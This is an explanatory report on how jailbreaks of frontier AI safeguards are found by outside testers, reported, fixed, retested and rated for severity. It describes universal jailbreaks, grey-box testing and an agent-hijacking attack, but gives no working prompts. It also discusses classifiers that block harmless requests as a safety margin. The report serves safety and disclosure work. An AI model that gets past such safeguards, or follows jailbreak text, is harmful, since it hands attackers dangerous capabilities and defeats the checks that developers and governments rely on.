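# How externally found AI safeguard bypasses are reported, fixed and retested

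## What safeguard bypasses are and who tests for them

A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of getting past the measures a developer built to prevent misuse of its AI model. These measures exist because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, can help with dangerous work such as writing code for a cyberattack or troubleshooting the growth of a pathogen. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, want to offer their models to the public without providing that kind of help.

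Developers let outsiders attack their safeguards in the weeks before a launch, and often after it. The outsiders report which attacks worked, the developer tries to fix the weaknesses, and in the better cases someone attacks again. It is far from clear how much this improves safety, because a fix that stops the team that reported a jailbreak may not stop someone else who has the same aim but tries a slightly different method.

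### One harmless request, layer by layer

Developers layer several defenses into a safeguard stack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one fairly fully. A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and has since followed it with GPT-6 Astra. To see how the layers work, suppose a programmer pastes in the code of a web shop's login page and asks why the page locks out customers who typed the right password.

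When a programmer asks for help debugging a login page, the request goes to the model, whose own training is the innermost layer of protection. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. This request isn't prohibited, so the model begins to answer. Around the model are classifiers, separate automated systems that flag or block harmful requests or outputs. A fast classifier checks only whether the topic is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A login page could well count as cybersecurity, in which case the conversation goes to a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The reasoner places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk part. Help with debugging a login page does not, so the programmer gets an answer.

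For higher-risk uses, two of the three GPT-5.6 models have a further classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it generates text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text until another check has examined it. In the outermost layer, automated systems look for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations. A user who keeps asking for help with chaining exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) can be given tighter settings or banned. OpenAI added to this with GPT-6 Astra, which itself refuses a broader range of cyber requests when the account looks risky.

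None of these layers catches everything. On a test set that OpenAI filled with difficult cases, the topic classifier and the reasoner together caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the cyber material. OpenAI is counting on other layers to catch what one misses. Anthropic takes the same approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring.

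Anthropic counts debugging among the benign uses that its cyber classifiers should allow, but warns that they will still block some of it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company keeps a "safety margin" of requests that it blocks despite believing them harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Blocking a harmless request is called a false positive. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead. The biology safeguards also blocked everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. An update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

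### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ widely in what they give access to. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the usual distinction between universal and non-universal, or narrow, jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak uses the same added text to get prohibited answers to many requests, while a narrow one works for a single prompt or a few. Anthropic also recognizes a minor kind, which gets a request past the classifiers but yields only harmless material that they block as a safety margin.

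Testers care most about universal jailbreaks because they make long harmful tasks easier. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a user can follow repeatedly through a harmful process that needs many exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that a serious cyber operation takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needs a new trick for every turn will get worse results and have to put in far more effort. A good universal jailbreak removes the need for new tricks, and it need not make the model much less capable. OpenAI turned blocking off and tested the best one its automated search had found on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family. The model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak.

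There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal", though. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds in more than 75% of attempts in at least one area of misuse. By that measure, FAR.AI's testers found many in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of its testing before launch. These results can both be true, because the two teams used different definitions and methods, and the institute's specialists had inside information about the safeguards. Whether testers find a universal jailbreak therefore depends on how they search as well as on the model.

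Developers focus their safeguards on a short list of severe harms, so a chatbot that is rude in a screenshot on social media may still be hard to jailbreak on those harms. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on the biological misuse requests its developer had chosen to guard, and about ten minutes on other harmful categories.

### The testers and what they can see

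External testers attack the safeguards without working for the developer. They come from three places.

The best-known testers are government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, test frontier models and their safeguards by arrangement with the companies. UK AISI says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary and are meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

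Contracted firms and a few non-profits, such as FAR.AI, test for safeguard bypasses at a developer's request. Four private organizations attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on June 3, 2026. OpenAI prefers to use the same organizations for each launch because they already know its rules and systems.

Independent researchers send developers what they find, sometimes through a bounty program that pays for reports. A developer may draw on all of these groups for one project. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper on classifier design, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank UK AISI, CAISI, FAR.AI and red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) who had support from the bounty platform HackerOne.

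Invited testers often have grey-box access, meaning they get some inside information, whereas an ordinary attacker sees only the model's responses. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the safety reasoner's step-by-step reasoning, and, in real time, the label the classifiers gave each attempt. In an earlier project on biological misuse, OpenAI also gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and model versions without certain guardrails, and switched off selected safeguard layers so that testers could probe the others separately.

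Such access makes testing more efficient, since a tester who can see which layer stopped an attempt knows what to work on next. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because a jailbreak that took a well-informed team six hours might take an outsider weeks, or the outsider might never find it. However, outsiders have no launch deadline, so they can keep trying for longer.

### From attack to launch

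A tester first attacks the safeguards and reports any bypass to the developer. The developer's staff then triage the report, which means they reproduce the bypass, judge how serious it is and decide what to do first. They make a fix, perhaps by retraining a classifier or tightening a policy, and then someone retests the safeguards. In a replay test, they run the reported attack again to see whether the safeguards now block it. In a fresh attack test, which is more demanding, testers who know about the fix look for a new way past the safeguards. One cycle of attack, report, fix and retest is a round.

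After the rounds of testing, the developer releases a particular model with particular safeguard settings, together called the launch configuration. It may differ from every version the testers attacked, because the developer may still be changing the safeguards in the last days before launch. Testing continues on the live product. OpenAI says it keeps a rapid response team for jailbreaks found after release, and Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Old findings are also useful. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked it against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks.

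### Why the software patch is an imperfect model

Much of this is deliberately borrowed from computer security, where outsiders have reported flaws to software makers for decades. In AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI examined how far those practices can be applied to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought bounty programs for safeguard bypasses could help as vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, want to borrow more from computer security, including an independent clearinghouse like the one that has coordinated software fixes among vendors since 1988.

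The comparison with software bugs works well for how people are organized, but less well for the repair itself. If a program crashes because it never checks the length of a file name, an engineer can find the line and add the check, and file names of the wrong length will no longer cause that crash. Many real patches are messier, but a software flaw often has a specific location, and removing it there removes it for every input.

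In simplified form, a classifier gives each request *x* a score *s*(*x*) and blocks the request when the score reaches a threshold *t*. It learns the scoring rule from examples that people or other models have labeled harmful or harmless, rather than following a handwritten one, so its scores for other requests are estimates. A jailbreak is a harmful request that scores below *t*. The developer can lower the threshold enough to block the attack, but this also blocks every harmless request that scored between the new and old thresholds. Or the developer can add the attack to the training examples and retrain, which raises the scores of similar requests by an amount that can't be known in advance. A close variant may still score too low, and a harmless request that looks similar may now score too high. Hayum writes that the boundary between what a model should refuse and what it should answer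 "remains exploitable" because training data only approximates it and no model generalizes perfectly.

In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 to block a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. But the company acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

There is disagreement about how large the difference is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programs the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts." Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, a report can help a developer block many attacks besides the one it describes, whereas a fix that generalizes poorly protects against little more than that one.

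No developer in this debate claims that jailbreaks will run out. Anthropic writes that making any model fully robust to them is "probably impossible", and adds in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models." Testers' results so far support this view. Davies said that his team had broken every model it had tried, and UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) attributes the same finding to UK AISI's December 2025 report.

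The effort an attack requires can change. Davies compared two models released six months apart. Bypassing the older one took about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while bypassing the newer one took more than seven hours. He credits the improvement more to targeted investment by the companies than to smarter models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic says it aimed to make any jailbreak of Fable 5 either narrow or very resource-intensive to produce, and to rely on monitoring to catch the rest.

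### Questions the cycle raises

If some jailbreaks will always exist, someone has to decide which ones matter, and for now that is mostly the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies grade reports by rubrics outsiders often cannot see, and that companies have a reason to give low grades because a successful universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Both men have reported jailbreaks or run an organization that does, so they have experience but also a stake. Anthropic has drafted a common scale with industry partners, and *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes another from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A common scale does not determine whose score counts when a company and a government disagree.

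Someone then has to check the fix. The developer can replay the attack itself, but it has a strong incentive to stop testing once the attack no longer works. An outside check takes more time and needs continued access, and both are scarce just before a launch. Outside checks do happen, though. For example, CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June change.

If a reported attack fails when replayed, this shows that it no longer works on the configuration tested, but gives little evidence about whether similar attacks would work. By the time GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

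## How a finding reaches the developer

A developer's staff can't fix a bypass until they can reproduce it, and reports often leave out the details they need. How quickly a finding reaches the right people depends on who found it. A government institute may talk to the developer's engineers every week, while someone the developer doesn't know may get only an automatic reply to an equally serious finding.

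### What a useful report contains

Suppose a researcher gets Claude to answer a prohibited question and emails Anthropic a screenshot. When someone at Anthropic types in the same question, Claude refuses. The researcher may have used an older model, or reached Claude through another company's coding tool instead of Anthropic's website. The screenshot doesn't show why the results differ, so Anthropic has to ask the researcher before it can go further.

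For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it, and where the reporter was, because local laws differ. Most of the twelve systems either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

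The report also has to give the exact steps, in order, so someone else can repeat them. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic pays nothing if its staff can't reproduce the problem from the report. It asks people who email it about jailbreaks to include enough detail to replicate them.

A bypass may fail even when someone follows the reported steps exactly, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a bypass works in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing only failures (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). They may then close the report as mistaken. If the report includes a count, such as 4 successes in 40 attempts, they can judge how many times to try.

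Reliability also affects how much a bypass matters, but developers can require too much of it. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes OpenAI for requiring that safety vulnerabilities be reproducible at least half the time. The objection is fair because an attacker can retry. Ten attempts with the bypass above would give a 65% chance of at least one success, unless failed attempts got the account banned first.

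Triage staff also need to know how many kinds of request the bypass works on, because one prohibited answer doesn't show whether a jailbreak is universal or narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* tested for this by requiring a single prompt to get answers to five set questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. Outside such a program, the reporter should list the requests that failed as well as those that worked.

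Knowing how much effort a finding took helps the developer judge who else could repeat it. UK AISI spent several months in 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that by the end of that period, a universal attack on the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while the testers were developing it. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably detect a real attacker doing the same work, and that the attacker would eventually lose the account. OpenAI would have had little basis for that judgment without a record of the flags.

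OpenAI had switched off account bans for UK AISI's testers, so the flags didn't stop them. A report that omits such grey-box access could make a bypass look easier to find than it is. But this access is a poor reason to dismiss a finding, since an outsider could still find the same weakness through luck or persistence.

Finally, the developer needs to know whether the method is already public or soon will be. If it is, attackers may use it before triage ends. The organizations that receive and coordinate reports told Longpre and colleagues that this information was critical for setting priorities, yet only two of the twelve systems included a question about it.

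The reporting forms in the survey ranged from 7 to 53 fields. The reporters consulted wanted short forms, while recipients wanted full information. A volunteer who faces 53 fields may give up or post the jailbreak on social media instead.

### Government institutes and contracted testers

Gaps in a report matter much less when the developer and the outside tester work together regularly, because the developer can ask about them. UK AISI began its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute worked directly with OpenAI's technical staff on specific problems. When the institute saw something worth examining in its results, OpenAI built a special configuration for the next tests. OpenAI triaged more than a dozen detailed reports in this way and changed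 its classifiers, products and account enforcement in response.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement with both governments. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact during critical phases and testers' direct access to its classifiers' scores. After its dispute with the US government over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify the appropriate officials of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so the government can test them independently.

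Continued contact also gives testers time to work out what they have found. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for a user. CAISI at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Jailbreaks may take longer to fix, because this attack relied partly on traditional software flaws, which engineers can often correct directly.

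These accounts come from the developers, who describe the channel as a success. OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, but it doesn't list the dozen or so findings or say how long each took to fix.

Contracted testers also know whom to contact at the developer. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, has personal contacts even at developers whose models it doesn't test before launch. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its experience as uneven. They write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide on their own when to update the safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a given finding.

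### Bounties under non-disclosure agreements

A researcher without a contract can apply to a bounty program. OpenAI and Anthropic each run one for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They then receive a list of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its live classifiers. Anthropic scores submissions with an internal rubric and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak.

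OpenAI invites researchers it already trusts and reviews applications from others. In July, it doubled its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and made its GPT-5.5 bounty an ongoing program (OpenAI, 2026). A few weeks later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, among other requests, called for programs that run all year instead of for a month or two, and cover cyber as well as biological, chemical and other weapons. OpenAI's change partly meets that request. Both companies' biology programs now run continuously, though only for people they have accepted.

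The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that Anthropic's and OpenAI's confidentiality terms silence researchers indefinitely and hide from governments and the public how often safeguards fail and how fast companies respond. Participants in Anthropic's program may say publicly that it exists and that they are in it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

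They also point out that the agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company. This could matter a great deal, because a jailbreak that works on one developer's model may well work on another's. However, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers security flaws in its systems, Anthropic does tell anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it separately to each organization.

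The agreements may deter some of the testers the programs are meant to attract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but felt the agreement was "a lot to ask." A few comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away. Anyone who stays away, or whom the company turns down, has to use a channel with weaker guarantees.

### Anthropic's open program for cyber jailbreaks

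Anthropic runs a more open channel, a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

Researchers can also see in advance what Anthropic considers harmful, which makes them less likely to spend time on something it never meant to prevent. The company published a detailed list of the cyber activities its classifiers should block, such as developing malware, and those they should allow, such as analyzing logs. It also listed topics the classifiers don't cover, including online scams and cheating in games. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation)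 doesn't count either, since Anthropic publishes those instructions itself.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want Anthropic to open the same kind of channel for biological and other jailbreaks. They suspect that the two programs differ more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk, since Anthropic opened the cyber channel just after the US government had forced it to suspend the model. The timing is consistent with that, but the risks may also differ. Software makers can patch the flaws that a cyber jailbreak helps people find, but there is no equivalent patch to protect the human body against a new pathogen, so Anthropic has some reason to guard biological methods more closely. That would justify restricting the details, but it doesn't explain why outsiders have no comparable way to report a biological jailbreak.

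### The general inbox and the in-product button

Anyone not covered by another channel can write to a general address, where one exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to disclose a biological jailbreak directly to developers. Anthropic does provide an email address for jailbreaks in the rules of its public security bounty, although the bounty itself excludes jailbreaks. In the same rules, Anthropic promises security researchers an acknowledgement within three business days, supports their right to publish at a coordinated time and says it won't sue those who act in good faith. It doesn't clearly extend any of these commitments to people who email it a jailbreak.

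The promise not to sue, known as a safe harbor, is particularly important because a researcher usually has to ask for prohibited material to find a jailbreak, and doing so breaks the developer's usage policy. Someone who reports the result without a safe harbor is admitting to a violation.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that other developers offer less, with Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all excluding jailbreaks from any vulnerability disclosure programs they have. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal in their country. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both options and found that neither had a place to describe how the answer was obtained, and that the thumbs-down brought no acknowledgement. Longpre and colleagues give a slightly more favorable account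 of Google, reporting that its vulnerability program accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack the company defines. But Google still sends reports about prohibited content elsewhere.

SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. The company may have read the report and acted on it, but a researcher who receives only an automated response can't tell whether anyone has opened the report or is working on it, and so can't judge whether to wait, write again or warn someone else.

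### Why developers want secrecy

If a researcher posts a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, anyone can use it, including people who could never have found it themselves. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep such jailbreaks private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this reason and don't want researchers to publish powerful jailbreaks.

A fix reduces the danger of publishing a jailbreak but may not remove it, because close variants may still work and attackers could use the published original to find them. Participants in bounty programs also learn which questions the developer tests and how its classifiers work, which would help an attacker even if every reported jailbreak had stopped working. These concerns support keeping exact prompts and safeguard details secret for a long time, but they give much weaker support to hiding, for example, that someone found a universal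 jailbreak in March and the company fixed it in June.

A company benefits from knowing which jailbreaks work, even if fixing them takes long-term work. Google argues that this slow repair makes jailbreaks unsuitable for disclosure programs, but a company can acknowledge reports while promising less about when it will fix the problem.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest another possible motive for silence, though no developer has given it as a reason. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence in court. A company that acknowledges a report of a chemical weapons jailbreak and then fixes the flaw slowly has created such a record. The incentive is real enough, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that it explains any particular company's silence.

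### Disclosure with a deadline

Computer security has long handled this problem with a compromise called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately and agrees to keep it from the public during an embargo, which traditionally lasted a few months. The software maker prepares a fix during that time, and the researcher can still warn other affected companies privately. When the embargo ends, the researcher may publish.

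The deadline protects the public while the fix is under way. It also puts pressure on the company, because the flaw will become public whether or not the company has acted. A permanent non-disclosure agreement removes that pressure. Anthropic follows the older system when it reports flaws in software. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms each flaw before Anthropic reports it to the software's maintainers, and the timeline is shorter for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

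Copying these deadlines exactly would be risky for jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows for cases in which no fix will be available for a long time. If an embargo ended after a few months in such a case, publication could help attackers without protecting anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more limited right to publish. Researchers would have to keep harmful answers and complete prompts secret, but could describe their work at a high level once the developer had fixed the problem or a reasonable period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. This would remove most of the secrecy that protects a company's reputation but keep most of what protects the public. People would still disagree about how much detail a high-level description can safely contain.

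### Reporting once to everyone affected

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several models may have to fill in a different form for each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

In ordinary software, a coordinator can take over much of this work, the best known being the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It accepts a report, works with the affected companies on fixes and an embargo, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. Because no single company runs the process, none can keep the finding secret indefinitely.

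Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built FLARE-AI to connect AI flaws to this system. It followed a 2024 workshop and a resulting 2025 paper by Longpre and others on third-party flaw disclosure. The workshop participants called for standardized flaw reports, disclosure programs for AI and better infrastructure for sharing findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

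The FLARE-AI form starts by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the form directs the user to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material, because even possessing it can be illegal. Otherwise, the user must complete at least six fields and can complete up to 30. The website turns the answers into a standard report that software can read. Users can download the report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and databases.

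If the user chooses CERT/CC, its experts and a specialist AI team at the university review the report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also add the flaw to the public catalog that security teams use to track known vulnerabilities. This could help a small company that builds its product on someone else's model and might otherwise never hear of the problem.

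Most of this is still a plan. When FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026, its creators called it a demo and said that it delivered reports to only a few organizations. Wider delivery would bring a new danger, because an unfixed jailbreak could leak from each additional recipient. Longpre and colleagues recognize that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and FLARE-AI doesn't keep one. But a universal jailbreak for biological weapons probably shouldn't go to every organization on the list, even if it's relevant to all of them.

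The largest developers already have a private exchange. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and that the forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, but both statements may be accurate because the exchange is confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to disclose how much they use the exchange, which would let outsiders judge whether a jailbreak reported to one company is likely to reach the rest.

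The US government has also set up a clearinghouse, but for software vulnerabilities. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on June 2, 2026, and published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury Secretary and other officials 30 days to form it with the voluntary cooperation of AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm those found and help distribute patches. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks. The clearinghouse would clearly cover a flaw that Claude finds in a bank's software, but it might not cover a way of getting Claude to look for such flaws. Anthropic nevertheless listed its promise to join among its commitments on sharing information about safeguards, so the companies and agencies involved may come to use the clearinghouse more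 broadly.

### Whether anyone can make a developer act

Whichever of these channels is used, the developer decides whether to fix a bypass. The institutes' agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary. CERT/CC can bring companies together and publish an advisory, but this coordination depends on the companies' cooperation. The June executive order rules out using its frontier-model provisions to require licensing or approval before release, and it gives outsiders no right enforceable in court.

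Laws that require companies to report incidents don't necessarily close this gap. Longpre and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as one framework beginning to require such reports, but they define an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation in the real world. A jailbreak that a tester finds before anyone misuses it may not meet that definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* also places incident reporting after the event, with information typically flowing from industry to an authority. A duty to report a problem to a regulator also doesn't in itself require the company to fix it by a certain date.

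Governments can still apply pressure by other means. The US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning of the Amazon report, and lifted them after Anthropic had trained its new classifier. An independent researcher can usually only threaten to publish, and publishing would breach the biology bounties' agreements.

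## How the severity of a bypass is rated

Suppose a developer's staff reproduce two bypasses and have to choose which to fix first. Thousands of people are already sharing the first, which gets the model to write simple attacks that anyone could copy from an online tutorial. The second took a specialist six weeks to find, and it lets the model discover serious software flaws that no other tool can detect.

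Security teams often start rating a software flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives it a score from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a bypass of Fable 5 was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It is developing the scale with its partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations a highly capable model for finding and patching bugs. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026).

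### Four scores and a total

A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes. One axis, capability gain, measures how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit frameworks. The top score, 4, is for output that would have severe consequences if misused and that either matches a domain expert's work or speeds experts up considerably. Unreliable output scores lower. For example, if the model lists fifty suspected flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the three.

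Breadth measures how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponization measures how much effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to run an attack. Anthropic means skill with language models here, and covers hacking skill under capability gain. A jailbreak that takes many careful retries can therefore score low on this axis even if its results would impress a professional.

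Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or trivial to find. It gets 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

The grader adds the four scores and uses a table in the draft to convert the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

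If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Graders may not lower that level, but they may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, for example because a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

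Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behavior across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input) from common tutorials is rated CJS-0. The tutorial-level bypass that thousands of people were sharing would also be CJS-0. The specialist's discovery would rate higher, though its low discoverability would lower its total score.

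Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the expected harm by the same factor, *k*. The harm is then proportional to *k* raised to the power *G* + *B* + *W* + *D*, where the letters stand for the four scores. This fits Anthropic's description of the scale as "logarithmic in spirit." It also explains why capability gain needs a special rule. A score of 0 for breadth leaves the harm unchanged, since a technique that works on a single target can still do damage there, but a jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing does no harm, whatever its other scores.

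### The Log4Shell example

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do, so a jailbreak's rating can change even if the jailbreak doesn't. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on affected servers.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that could find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, and assumes that no other tool or model could at the time. That jailbreak rates as severe because it gives an attacker a new and dangerous capability. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the model has done essentially the same thing, but the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0.

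Staff therefore need to date each rating and revisit it while the bypass remains open. The rating may fall as public tools improve. It may also rise, because a technique that scored 0 for discoverability when only one researcher knew about it gets the full score once someone posts it online.

The example also shows why graders need to be able to raise a level. A jailbreak that could find only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, because breadth measures the number of vulnerabilities, regardless of how many computers have them. Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to rate a jailbreak above its calculated level.

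The available tools can improve quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos, the more capable Anthropic model behind Fable 5, did so in 56. In a second test, which required a more demanding kind of exploit, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other downloadable models never succeeded. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, though it also cited a CAISI report with a similar finding. If these results hold up, a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to write exploits would probably provide a smaller capability gain after GLM-5.3's release than before.

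### Whether weaker models should lower the score

A jailbreak can get a lower severity rating if another company's model will also help an attacker. Fixing a jailbreak with a stricter classifier will block more harmless requests from legitimate users, and it adds very little safety if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic makes this argument about finding vulnerabilities. If many widely available models can already find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to be able to find and fix it too.

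The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, published in November 2026, takes a similar approach. Ferreira gives the example of getting a model to run a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Attackers can already buy one on the black market or use a model with fewer safeguards, so the jailbreak gains them nothing. The jailbreak would score higher if it produced a better attack than they could buy.

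This approach can underrate a jailbreak when the alternative is another jailbroken model. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and researchers jailbreak both. Each company can say that attackers could use the other's model instead, so each can rate the severity of its own jailbreak at zero. Neither has a reason to fix its jailbreak first, even though fixing both would leave attackers worse off.

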